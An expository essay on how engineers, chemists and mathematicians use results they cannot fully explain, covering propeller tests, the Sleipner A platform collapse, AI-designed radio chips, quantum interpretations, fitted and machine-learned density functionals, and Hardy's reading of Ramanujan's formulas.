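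Tests can replace theory where no adequate theory exists. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and E. P. Lesley of Stanford University tested model propellers in a wind tunnel, when theory could not predict performance accurately enough for designers to choose between shapes. They began with 48 models. *The Durand Lesley propeller collection* (2015), a Just Car Guy blog post about the surviving models, describes how they systematically varied the dimensions that define a blade's shape, along with the air speed and rotation speed. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti later made the work a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, arguing that engineers can get the data they need for design by varying parameters in this way, without waiting for a useful theory.

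Durand and Lesley did need some theory to apply their results to full-size propellers. The angle at which air meets the blades depends on the ratio V/(ND), where V is the airspeed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. A model 0.9 metres across, turning 30 times a second in a wind of 27 metres per second, has a ratio of 1. So does a propeller of the same shape 2.7 metres across, turning 20 times a second at 54 metres per second. The two should therefore have nearly the same efficiency, with a small difference because the effects of the air's viscosity and compressibility scale differently. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, checked the wind-tunnel results against propellers on a flying aircraft. A designer could then work out a propeller's performance from the measurements without knowing why one blade did better than another.

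### How engineers use mathematics at work

Phillip Kent and Richard Noss, mathematics education researchers, interviewed engineers and managers at civil engineering firms and joined them in their daily work. In *The mathematical components of engineering expertise*, they ask where the complex mathematics of modern engineering is done, since the engineers they interviewed seemed to do little of it. Much of it was in software, which they found in every part of the design process. The rest was done by a small group of analytical specialists, a few per cent of the professional engineers at one firm, who handled problems that general design engineers could not readily solve. Structural engineers often send such problems to outside consultants, including university researchers.

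Most of the engineers in that firm did not understand the harder mathematics themselves, but they knew whom to ask. Kent and Noss also thought that mathematics was indirectly useful to engineers. An engineer may never write out a matrix at work, but learning matrix algebra helps them understand engineering principles they do use.

For *The Mathematical Disposition of Structural Engineers*, Gainsburg (2007) observed structural engineers in two firms and described their attitude to mathematics as "skeptical reverence". They respected it, but used engineering judgement to decide how to apply it. The experienced engineers rarely applied a procedure unchanged, and drew on a deep understanding of how real structures behave to select, adapt and sometimes override procedures. For *Learning to Model in Engineering*, she interviewed and observed twenty people, from first-year students to veteran civil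 engineers, and again found that engineers had to adapt established theory and methods to each project.

These findings are consistent if engineers can delegate the derivation of a formula more safely than they can delegate knowledge of what it describes. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The studies cover a few firms, mostly in civil and structural engineering, and *Mathematical expertise of Mechanical Engineers* points out that outsiders visiting a firm find it hard to understand the work quickly.

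Engineers also use rough calculations and rules of thumb to solve problems quickly. Barner, Brown and Linton studied these methods in a structural engineering workplace and in undergraduate courses. They write that universities have pushed them aside in favor of more precise and theoretical ones. They also report that firms believe graduates are unprepared to use the rough methods on messy real problems.

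### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the construction company Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger to test it before fitting the deck. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* reports that the people on board heard a loud bang at 05.49, then two smaller ones. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank, imploded on the way down and hit the bottom hard enough to register 3 on the Richter scale. Nobody died. The total loss was about 700 million US dollars.

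*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains what went wrong. The engineering firm responsible for the design had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to support the deck. Where the straight inner walls of neighbouring cells met, they enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the tops of the cells went under, and the water pressed on walls that had no water on the other side. The designers couldn't make the walls much thicker, because the base would then have been too heavy to float or too unstable to tow. For the same reason, engineers accept rather low safety factors for such platforms.

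The designers used finite element analysis to work out the forces in the walls. The software divides a structure into small pieces, or elements, that meet at shared points. It approximates the movement within each element with a simple function, such as a straight line or a gentle curve from one point to the next. At every shared point, the forces from the surrounding elements must balance the load. This gives a large set of equations, which the software solves together to find how far each point moves. It then calculates how much each element has deformed, and from that the stress inside it.

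If the elements are too large or badly shaped, their simple patterns of deformation cannot match the real one. The forces at the shared points still balance the load, but the stresses inside the elements may not. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, says the usual remedy is to use smaller elements, and lists hand calculations among the techniques to consider.

The analysis of Sleipner A underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls by a reported 47%, or about 45% according to NAFEMS (2016). Shear is the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the part next to it. The pressure under 65 metres of seawater is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so the total force on a strip of wall one metre high and, say, four metres long is 2,600 kilonewtons. The two ends have to carry all of it, 1,300 kilonewtons each. A figure 47% too low would be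 about 690 kilonewtons per end, which would account for little more than half the load.

The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. Compression along a wall helps concrete resist shear, but the rules they used, from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, greatly overstated this effect. Because of these two errors, they left stirrups out of the part of the wall that failed, though they included them lower down in the same walls. Stirrups are steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and strengthen it against shear.

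Engineers express the pressure on such a wall as head, the depth of water that would produce it. Collins and colleagues' figures show how much the calculated strength differed from the real strength.

| Head of water | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure of the wall, according to the later analysis |
| 65 m | Estimated head when the wall actually failed |
| 70 m | Head the wall needed to resist safely |
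| 105 m | The same head with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure of the wall, according to the code |

The later analysis also used finite elements, but with a model of reinforced concrete that University of Toronto researchers had developed from their own experiments. Its first run predicted failure at 62 metres. Further runs showed that the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more if the stirrups had continued higher, or if certain steel bars across the corner of the tricell had been half a metre longer. Either change would probably have saved the base that morning, though neither would have restored the full safety factor. Norwegian Contractors' own inquiry reached the same main conclusion, and its full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

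Correcting the software would have taken a long time, and each day without gas production cost perhaps a million dollars. The engineers therefore designed the replacement by hand, using the slide-rule-era methods their predecessors had used for the first platforms of this type. By the time new computer results were available, the design was finished and most of the structure was standing. The new base was fitted with its deck in April 1993.

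### Understanding or checking

On one reading of the accident, the designers trusted software without understanding enough to doubt it. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, calls for more emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching. Collins and colleagues recommend that engineers always make simple hand calculations to check the computer and improve their own understanding. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016) adds that engineers can often predict from experience where the largest forces will be.

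Another reading is that the checks failed. The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, and identified the critical places for engineers to check by hand. But it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, so it did not identify them as critical, and the hand checks missed them too. The project's expensive and very formal quality assurance did not catch the mistakes either.

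Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, rejects the search for a culprit and concludes that there was "NO ERROR", meaning that the designers broke no established rule. The rules left room for judgement, the team used it to make the structure lighter, and the design passed certified quality checks and outside review. Norwegian Contractors had already delivered eleven platforms of this type. Wackers argues that investigators who start from a disaster will look for a mistake and find one, even if nobody could easily have recognised it as a mistake beforehand.

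He is right that hindsight makes the tricells look more obvious than they were among thousands of other locations. But anyone who had added up the forces on that wall could have found before the accident that the shear figure was wrong. They would have needed to know only that the ends of a wall must carry the load on it, not how the software solved its equations. This suggests that the designers needed an independent check more than they needed to understand the software, though whoever made that check would have had to understand structures.

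The design code's figure of 120 metres is above the 105 metres that the safety factor required. If that figure already allows for the correct shear, as the comparison with the real failure suggests, a designer who followed the code would have approved the wall even with perfect software. The safety factor of 1.5 was too small to offset a rule that overestimated the wall's strength by a factor of nearly two. Only testing similar walls or using more stirrups than the code required would have helped.

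### Radio chips that their designers cannot explain

The engineers who designed Sleipner A could find out afterwards why the wall broke, but designers of radio-frequency chips now use structures that work for reasons they cannot explain. These chips send and receive signals in phones and car radars, and their metal parts guide and filter the signals. Engineers traditionally build these parts from shapes whose behaviour they know, such as coils and straight lines. In inverse design, they instead specify the behaviour they want, and a computer searches for a shape that produces it.

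Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University published such a method in December 2024, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. The computer divides an area into a grid of tiles and selects which to fill with metal. A neural network, trained on simulated examples, quickly estimates how each pattern will behave, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly alters and combines the best patterns. The resulting designs look like QR codes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*.

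The group had some of the circuits made and measured them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You makes the weaker claim that the circuits matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them.

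Measurements at a chip's terminals show that it works but not how. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) therefore mapped the electric field across one design, a filter made of a grid of 13 by 13 tiles on a circuit board. The filter lets through more than 92% of a signal's power up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1% above 9.5 gigahertz, in close agreement with simulation. They mapped the field by moving a small, mostly glass probe over the filter in steps of half a tile. At low frequencies, the signal followed a continuous metal path, as in an ordinary transmission line. Standing waves appeared near the cut-off, and at 10 gigahertz the field stayed close to the input. These patterns somewhat resembled those in a conventional filter, so at least this design works more conventionally than its appearance suggests.

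A group at the University of Southern California produces equally strange layouts without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes Vinay Chenna's program, which starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal at random, in up to seven layers. It simulates the circuit after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. A commercial foundry has made the chips, and one set of amplifiers was more than 30% efficient. The search is easy to follow, but Chenna said that his group had no explanation for why the shapes work. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly thirty years, could not explain why they outperform his own designs.

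Simulators predict what these layouts do by solving the well-established equations of electromagnetism, and their answers agree well with measurements. Designers can therefore find a layout's limits by simulating it under other conditions, which users of a purely empirical formula cannot do. But when a layout misses its target, engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong and fix it, according to *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026).

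Interest in automating this work has grown quickly. In 2025 a US semiconductor consortium announced nearly 10 million dollars for a Princeton-led project, one of three awards totalling about 30 million (Princeton University, *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, 2025). In *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026), a language model operated the standard design programs. With some human direction, it designed a transmitter for frequencies around 245 gigahertz from parts a radio engineer would recognise, such as an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna.

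Zhou and Sengupta asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to explain the unfamiliar layouts. Given 22 layouts as text and no calculator or simulator, it had to describe each one as an equivalent circuit, a network of familiar components that should behave the same way. It correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22. Its numerical predictions had roughly the right shape but were about 16% too low in frequency, and it identified the intended frequency of only three of the eight designs that a genetic algorithm had produced.

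They then gave the model seven designs that had missed their targets, and allowed it to change up to twelve tiles in each and run five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, it identified a metal plate connected only to ground and changed two tiles to connect the plate to the signal path instead. The original design lost 17% of the signal's power. The model predicted the loss would fall to 9%, and the simulation gave 10%.

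An engineer can check this kind of explanation because it consists of inductors and capacitors like those in Heaviside's circuits. Correctly predicting what an edit will do is also better evidence of understanding than a plausible description. But Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair only once and checked the results only in simulation. They also did not test whether random edits, with the same number of tiles and simulations, would have repaired as many designs.

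## Quantum theory and the fitted formulas of computational chemistry

Chip designers who can't explain a layout still agree on what the equations of electromagnetism describe. Physicists all calculate with quantum mechanics in the same way, but they disagree about what its central symbol stands for. Chemists, who apply the theory to molecules, have a further problem, because exact calculations take too much computing power for all but the smallest molecules. They use approximations instead, some of which contain dozens of numbers whose only justification is that they fit the data.

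### The Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wavefunction. Physicists can use the wavefunction to calculate a number, called an amplitude, for each possible result of a measurement. In 1926 Max Born proposed that the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude.

Suppose a photon, a particle of light, arrives at a polarising filter with its polarisation at 30 degrees to the filter's axis. The filter will either let it through or absorb it. The amplitudes for these two outcomes are cos 30° = 0.866 and sin 30° = 0.5, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If a thousand such photons arrive, about 750 get through, but the theory does not predict which ones.

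Two polarising filters at right angles to each other block all light, because cos 90° is 0. But if a third filter is placed between them at 45°, some light gets through. Half of the photons that pass the first filter also pass the middle one and leave it polarised at 45°, so half of those pass the last filter.

Physicists agree on these figures but disagree about what the photon was like before it reached a filter, and about whether the wavefunction describes the photon itself or only what people can predict about it.

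### A survey of physicists

For quantum theory's centenary in 2025, the journal Nature asked researchers what they thought the theory meant. According to *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's report, the journal e-mailed more than 15,000 people whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and also invited those at an anniversary meeting on the island of Heligoland. More than 1,100 replied, roughly 7%, and most of them were physicists. People who care about such questions may have been more likely to answer.

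| Favoured interpretation | Share | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | A particle's properties have no fixed values until a measurement |
| Epistemic | 17% | The theory describes knowledge about the world, not physical reality |
| Many worlds | 15% | The wavefunction is real, and each outcome happens in a different branch |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% | Particles always have definite paths, which a wave guides |
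| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The wavefunction sometimes settles on one state without a measurement |
| Relational | 4% | Quantum states describe relationships between systems |

When asked about the wavefunction, 47% of respondents called it simply a useful tool, 36% thought it represented something real, and 8% thought it described subjective beliefs about experimental outcomes. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29% said it was real and 63% said it represented information about probabilities. When asked whether an unobserved electron travelling towards a screen with two slits goes through both, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and others considered it merely adequate or a useful tool in some circumstances. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025)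 broke the answers down by career stage and found a variety of views in every generation.

Renato Renner, a theoretical physicist at ETH Zurich, was surprised that people who chose the same interpretation often gave different answers to the follow-up questions. He took this as a sign that many researchers use the theory without engaging deeply with what it means. He didn't object to that, saying, "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me."

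One can also reply that these physicists do understand quantum mechanics, at least by Dirac's criterion of foreseeing results without solving the equation. Someone who knows the Born rule can tell at once that light will appear when the third filter goes in at 45 degrees and vanish again if they turn that filter parallel to either of the others. De Regt and Dieks would count a theory that allows such foresight as intelligible.

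This seems right, but understanding, as defined here, also includes knowing what the terms stand for. A user who mistakes the meaning of L in the pendulum formula enters the wrong number. Disagreement about what the wavefunction stands for does not cause such errors, because everyone agrees on how amplitudes relate to measurements. The interpretations broadly predict the same results, so a believer in many worlds and a follower of Niels Bohr will both expect 750 photons.

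Spontaneous collapse is a partial exception. Versions of it change the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum theory, so that a large enough object cannot stay in several states at once for long. If one of these versions is correct, the standard equation stops being accurate beyond some limit that nobody has yet found. In the survey, 58% thought experiments would help decide between viable approaches.

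### Replacing the wavefunction with a density

Chemists rarely need to settle what the wavefunction is, but they need to calculate with it. The amount of computation grows extremely fast with the number of electrons, because a molecule's wavefunction depends on the positions of all of them. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so its wavefunction depends on 30 coordinates. Storing it on a grid with only ten points per coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers. Practical methods are far more efficient than this, but the accurate ones are still too slow for most molecules of interest.

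Density functional theory avoids the problem by working with the electron density, ρ, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates no matter how many electrons there are, so storing it on the same coarse grid would take a thousand numbers.

It isn't obvious that so much smaller a description is enough. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that it is, for a molecule in its ground state (its state of lowest energy). The energy is a *functional* of the density, which means that some rule takes the whole function ρ and returns a single number. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a practical way to use this result, by splitting the energy into four parts:

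E[ρ] = T[ρ] + E_ext[ρ] + E_H[ρ] + E_xc[ρ]

T is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they did not repel one another but still had the same density. E_ext is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and E_H is the energy of their repulsion, calculated as if their charge were spread out in a continuous cloud. Chemists can calculate all three. The last part, E_xc, is the exchange-correlation energy, which is the difference between the true energy and the sum of the other three. It is needed partly because the continuous cloud leaves out the way electrons of the same spin keep apart because of the Pauli exclusion principle (exchange) and the way all electrons keep apart because they repel one another (correlation).

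Nobody knows a usable formula for E_xc. *MN15*, a paper that introduced one approximation, calls the exact functional "essentially unknowable".

A calculation starts with a guess at the density. The program uses this guess to work out the forces on an electron, solves a separate equation for each electron, and adds up the results to get a new density. It then repeats these steps with the new density until the answer stops changing. For simple approximations to E_xc, doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

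Chemists usually aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of this size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five. Approximations can miss the target badly even in simple cases. A lone electron has no other electron to repel it, but E_H still includes the repulsion of its own charge cloud, which E_xc should cancel exactly. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (Sim, Song and Burke, 2018) reports errors of 36 to 50 kcal/mol with four popular functionals for one electron shared between two protons 5 ångströms apart.

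### Where the fitted coefficients come from

The oldest approximation treats each small region of a molecule as if it belonged to a uniform gas of electrons. Theory gives the exchange energy of such a gas, in atomic units, as −0.739 times the integral of ρ^(4/3). Molecules are far from uniform, so developers multiply the quantity inside the integral by an *enhancement factor*, which depends, for example, on how steeply the density changes. Many functionals, called hybrids, also include some exchange energy calculated from the individual electrons' wavefunctions.

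Developers can choose the enhancement factor by using exact constraints, which are facts that theorists have proved about the unknown functional. For example, if every distance in an electron cloud halves, the exchange energy must double. The functionals PBE (1996) and SCAN (2015) came from this approach. John Perdew, who helped develop both, defends the approach in *Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms* (Kaplan, Levy and Perdew, 2022).

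Other developers fit the factor to data. They write it as a sum of many terms, each with an adjustable coefficient, and calculate the energies of a large set of reactions whose true energies they know. They then choose the coefficients that make the errors smallest. Donald Truhlar's group at the University of Minnesota has produced a widely used family of functionals this way. *The quest for a universal density functional* (Peverati and Truhlar, 2012) describes the long-term goal as a functional with good accuracy for all problems. MN15, one of the family, has 59 such coefficients, including the share of exchange calculated from the electrons' wavefunctions.

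An engineer can connect the single fitted n in Manning's formula with the roughness of a surface, but most of MN15's coefficients have no such physical meaning. Pederson and Burke write in *The difference between molecules and materials* that hundreds of fitted functionals are now in use and that many neglect the exact constraints. Users often choose a functional by looking up which did best on molecules like theirs.

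### Better energies and worse densities

For years developers judged functionals by how accurate their energies were, and assumed that a functional with more accurate energies was closer to the exact one. Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*. The exact functional would give both the correct density and the correct energy, so a functional approaching it should improve on both.

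They calculated densities with 128 functionals, old and new, for 14 atoms and ions:

- with two electrons: B³⁺, C⁴⁺, N⁵⁺, O⁶⁺, F⁷⁺ and Ne⁸⁺
- with four electrons: Be, B⁺, C²⁺, N³⁺, O⁴⁺, F⁵⁺ and Ne⁶⁺
- with ten electrons: Ne

B³⁺, for instance, is a boron atom that has lost three of its five electrons. The reference densities came from coupled-cluster theory, a method that works with the wavefunction and takes a lot of computation. Medvedev and colleagues compared the density, its gradient (how steeply it changes) and its Laplacian (roughly, how sharply it curves) at a series of distances from the nucleus. They divided the root-mean-square error in each by the error of an average functional to make the three comparable, then ranked the functionals by their largest errors.

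Until the early 2000s, newer functionals tended to have better densities. After that, densities tended to get worse, even though energy errors on standard sets of molecules kept falling. Medvedev attributed the decline to flexible functionals whose forms developers had chosen because they suited fitting. A commentary in the same issue of Science, *A conundrum for density functional theory* (2017), warned in its subtitle that such calculations may sometimes get "the right results for the wrong reasons".

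Fitting to energies can have this effect because small errors in the density barely change the energy. A calculation looks for the density with the lowest energy, and near that minimum, doubling the error in the density roughly quadruples the resulting error in the energy. A flexible enhancement factor can therefore develop wiggles that help it match the reference energies but distort the density.

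The error in the density can even make the energy more accurate, by cancelling another error. Sim and colleagues split a functional's energy error into the error it would have on the exact density and the further error from using its own density instead. For a hydrogen atom, these are 2.0 and −1.7 kcal/mol for MN15, so its total error is only 0.3 kcal/mol. Functionals built from constraints can benefit too, as PBE does for hydrogen, where errors of 0.4 and −0.4 kcal/mol leave a total of almost exactly zero. Berkeley thought that the calculus gave correct answers through a similar cancellation of errors.

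### Objections and replies

The chemist Kasper Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"*, objected that the argument rested on nine functionals that departed from the trend. All nine came from one research group and almost all from 2011 and 2012, while the only two functionals from 2014 and 2015 followed the trend. He also objected that ten of the 14 atoms were ions with charges from +3 to +8, whose electrons are packed far more tightly than in ordinary chemistry. The energy errors came from molecules and the density errors from atoms, so the study had not compared the two for the same systems.

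Kepp made that comparison using the energy needed to remove the two outer electrons from each four-electron ion. For B⁺ the measured value is 63.085 electronvolts. B3LYP, a popular hybrid with three fitted parameters, was off by 0.03 electronvolts. PBE0, which had done well in the density test, was among the worst, with an error nearly ten times as large. Across the ions, energy errors increased almost linearly with density errors. M06-2X, a Minnesota functional that Medvedev and colleagues had ranked very low, did well in the energy comparison.

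*Electron density errors and density-driven exchange-correlation energy errors* (Mezei, Csonka and Kállay, 2017) summarises a published reply by Medvedev and colleagues, who had meant the atoms and ions only to reveal internal problems in the functionals, not to represent chemistry. Kepp's straight lines were also to be expected, because both kinds of error grow with the nuclear charge when the number of electrons stays the same.

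Mezei and colleagues then repeated the test with 20 functionals and more accurate reference densities, adding ten small molecules, such as water and carbon monoxide, to the original atoms. They averaged the errors instead of using the largest, which changed some of the rankings. M06-L, another Minnesota functional, clearly beat the old uniform-gas approximation, whereas the two had been about level in the original study. But the best functional of each type was still one its developers had not fitted to data, and Mezei and colleagues concluded that the main message held.

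Sim and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. The error in an energy is a single number, but a density is a function, and there are endless ways to turn its error into a number. In the helium atom, for example, the density from M11, a recent Minnesota functional, crosses the exact density at six distances from the nucleus. If one measures the error only at those distances, M11 has no error and beats every other functional. They proposed measuring density errors by their effect on the energy instead, and by that measure found no evidence that fitted functionals do worse. Kieron Burke, one of the three, had helped to create PBE, so he was not simply defending his own type of functional.

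Their argument shows that a ranking by density depends on what the density is for, but it doesn't remove the worry. A molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its charge is spread, comes directly from the density, so errors that cancel in the energy don't help a chemist who needs the dipole moment. Sim and colleagues' own figures also show some fitted functionals doing worse. For the helium atom, the energy error due to the density is 3.9 kcal/mol with MN15 and only 0.7 with PBE.

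They also describe a check that requires no knowledge of a functional's coefficients. The user evaluates the functional on two quite different densities and compares the energies. For the energy needed to break hydrogen chloride into atoms, PBE's result changes by only 0.2 kcal/mol, so errors in the density hardly matter. For sodium chloride with its atoms pulled 6 ångströms apart, it changes by 14 kcal/mol. In this case, replacing PBE's density with one from Hartree–Fock theory, an older method that works with the wavefunction, reduces PBE's error from 10 kcal/mol to 3.5.

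### Fitting to densities as well as energies

*Density Constraints Overcome the Energy-Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (Chen, Truhlar and He, November 2026) settles part of the dispute. It uses a neural network to add a correction to PBE or SCAN. Chen and colleagues trained each network once on six energies alone and once, with nothing else changed, on the same energies plus the densities of 11 atoms, ions and two-atom molecules. They tested the resulting functionals on the energies needed to break 103 molecules into atoms and on the densities of 98 molecules. They measured the density error as the squared difference from the reference density, added up over all space.

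| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Density error (thousandths of an atomic unit) |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE, correction trained on energies | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE, correction trained on both | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN, correction trained on energies | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN, correction trained on both | 3.3 | 0.29 |

With PBE, training on energies alone improved the energies but worsened the densities, the same pattern Medvedev and colleagues had reported. Training on both energies and densities improved both. The networks trained only on energies also did badly on unfamiliar molecules. For molecules containing elements not in the training data, the one based on PBE was less accurate than uncorrected PBE.

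Chen and colleagues also refitted MN15's 59 coefficients to 1,500 reaction energies, this time requiring the functional to give accurate densities for 98 molecules. On 145 other atoms, ions and molecules, the density error fell from 26.05 to 1.19. Energy errors on reactions outside the fit also fell, by about 45%. The new functional has as many coefficients as the old one, which is strong evidence that their number did not cause the bad densities.

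The same test answers Kepp's doubt about chemical relevance, at least for MN15. MN15's density error on those 145 species was about 19 times that of PBE0. Other fitted functionals did much better, and ωB97M-V matched PBE0. All these figures use one of the measures that Sim and colleagues consider arbitrary. But the dipole moments and related properties don't depend on that choice and weren't used in the fit, and they also improved, by an average of 14% over MN15. Truhlar, whose group created MN15, was one of the three researchers who did this work.

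### Skala

Microsoft's functional Skala has 385,217 parameters, far more than MN15. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a neural network that calculates the enhancement factor at each point of a grid covering the molecule. It uses ordinary inputs such as the density, its gradient and the local kinetic energy. Unlike most earlier functionals of similar cost, it also combines information from different points, through a coarser grid centred on the atoms. In comparisons across several training runs, this step cut the average error by about half.

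Luise and colleagues trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with accurate wavefunction methods. They first trained the network to match the accurate energies using fixed densities from B3LYP. An untrained network's own densities would be useless, and training on them might lead it to offset one error with another. In a second, much shorter stage, they trained the network on densities it produced itself.

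The standard test for functionals is GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. Skala's weighted average error is 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the best conventional hybrid in the comparison, and 6.38 for B3LYP. Skala comes first on 32 of the 55 sets. Its average error is 1.23 kcal/mol on W4-17, a set of the energies needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms. On the 183 molecules that do not involve an especially difficult kind of electronic structure, its error is 0.92 kcal/mol, which is within chemical accuracy. Hybrids take roughly three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate the exchange-correlation part of a calculation.

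The averages combine very different results. On a set of artificial molecules, Skala's error is 2.57 kcal/mol and its nearest rival's is 14.52. Luise and colleagues removed from the training data any molecule of more than two atoms that also appeared in the two main tests, but other artificial molecules remained, which may account for some of the lead. On different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, Skala's error is 8.16 kcal/mol and B3LYP's is 2.40. On a set of problems designed to expose an electron's spurious repulsion of itself, Skala's error is 12.68 kcal/mol and M06-2X's is 8.67.

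Skala's densities seem good in the tests done so far. Luise and colleagues checked them using the dipole moments of 151 structures. Energies and dipole moments improved together during most of the second stage of training, the opposite of the pattern Medvedev and colleagues found, and Skala's final dipole errors were smaller than those of all seven conventional functionals in the comparison. Dipole moments are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of densities, because two different densities can give the same dipole moment.

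Skala is generally opaque, in the sense that nobody can explain its answers by looking at its parameters. But the network supplies only E_xc, about a tenth of the total energy in a neon atom, and the other three terms are ordinary physics. Luise and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a learned functional to work on unfamiliar molecules. In the worst case, they write, Skala does about as well as conventional functionals that take similar amounts of computation.

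They also say that the training data include very little about transition metals and almost nothing about molecules whose electrons are strongly correlated. Skala relies on a conventional add-on formula for dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules that are not bonded to each other.

Other groups have begun to test Skala on a wider range of systems. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) includes benchmarks on molecular crystals, ice and solids. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) assesses Skala on the energies of excited molecules. It also mentions DM21, an earlier learned functional that has had trouble with transition metals. For these metals, DM21's repeated calculation of the density may fail to settle, which at least lets the user see that something is wrong.

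### Constraints on learned functionals

Developers can build an exact constraint into a learned functional's structure, or penalise violations during training. Luise and colleagues built in only a few:

- *Scaling at high density.* When an electron cloud is already very dense and every distance in it halves, the exchange-correlation energy must approximately double.
- *Size consistency.* The energy of two molecules far apart must equal the sum of their separate energies.
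- *The Lieb–Oxford bound.* The exchange-correlation energy can't be more negative than a fixed multiple of the integral of ρ^(4/3). Skala satisfies this because its enhancement factor has an upper limit.

Skala's developers left out another constraint to see whether the network would learn it. Electrons move faster when they avoid one another, so correlation must increase the kinetic energy. A version of Skala trained only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms mostly violated this rule, but the version trained on all the data satisfied it for every atom they checked. That is encouraging, but a learned constraint, unlike one built into the network's structure, may fail in cases nobody has tested.

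Some constraints apply to the whole calculation. To find the density, a program needs the exchange-correlation potential, which describes how E_xc changes when the density changes slightly. *Machine-learned Laplacian-level density functional from exact exchange-correlation potentials and energies* (2026) points out that a network trained to predict only the potential may produce one that matches no energy functional. Without such a functional, a search for the lowest energy has no sound basis.

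AI agents now search for functionals too. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026), each candidate had to pass four checks as well as fit the data. For example, its exchange energy in a uniform gas had to be within 0.5% of the correct value, and its results could not depend much on how fine a grid the program used. The developers also ran the search without penalties for failing the checks, and the results convinced them that enforcing the checks was essential.

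## Ramanujan's formulas and appreciation without understanding

Chemists judge a fitted functional mainly by its errors, while mathematicians also judge formulas by their depth or beauty, usually when they understand them. In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had to judge formulas he could not explain. They came in a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training in mathematics.

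### Hardy reads the letter

In his letter of 16 January, Ramanujan listed more than a hundred theorems without indicating how he had found them. According to Science Musings (1987), Hardy recognised a few as known results and proved others with difficulty, but had never seen anything like the rest. The ones he proved included some definite integrals, which gave him more trouble than he expected even though he was an expert on them.

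The theorems that defeated him were on the last page and concerned continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. One of them was

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2] e^(2π/5)

Anyone with a calculator can check this. The part of the fraction written out here already gives 0.998136045, and so does the right-hand side. But the calculation doesn't show why powers of e should combine to produce the square root of 5.

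Hardy at first suspected a fraud. He and his colleague J. E. Littlewood went through the formulas after dinner, and before midnight they decided that the writer was a genius. In a lecture more than twenty years later, Hardy explained that only a mathematician of the highest class could have written such formulas, and that they must be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also thought the writer must be honest, because great mathematicians are more common than frauds that skilled.

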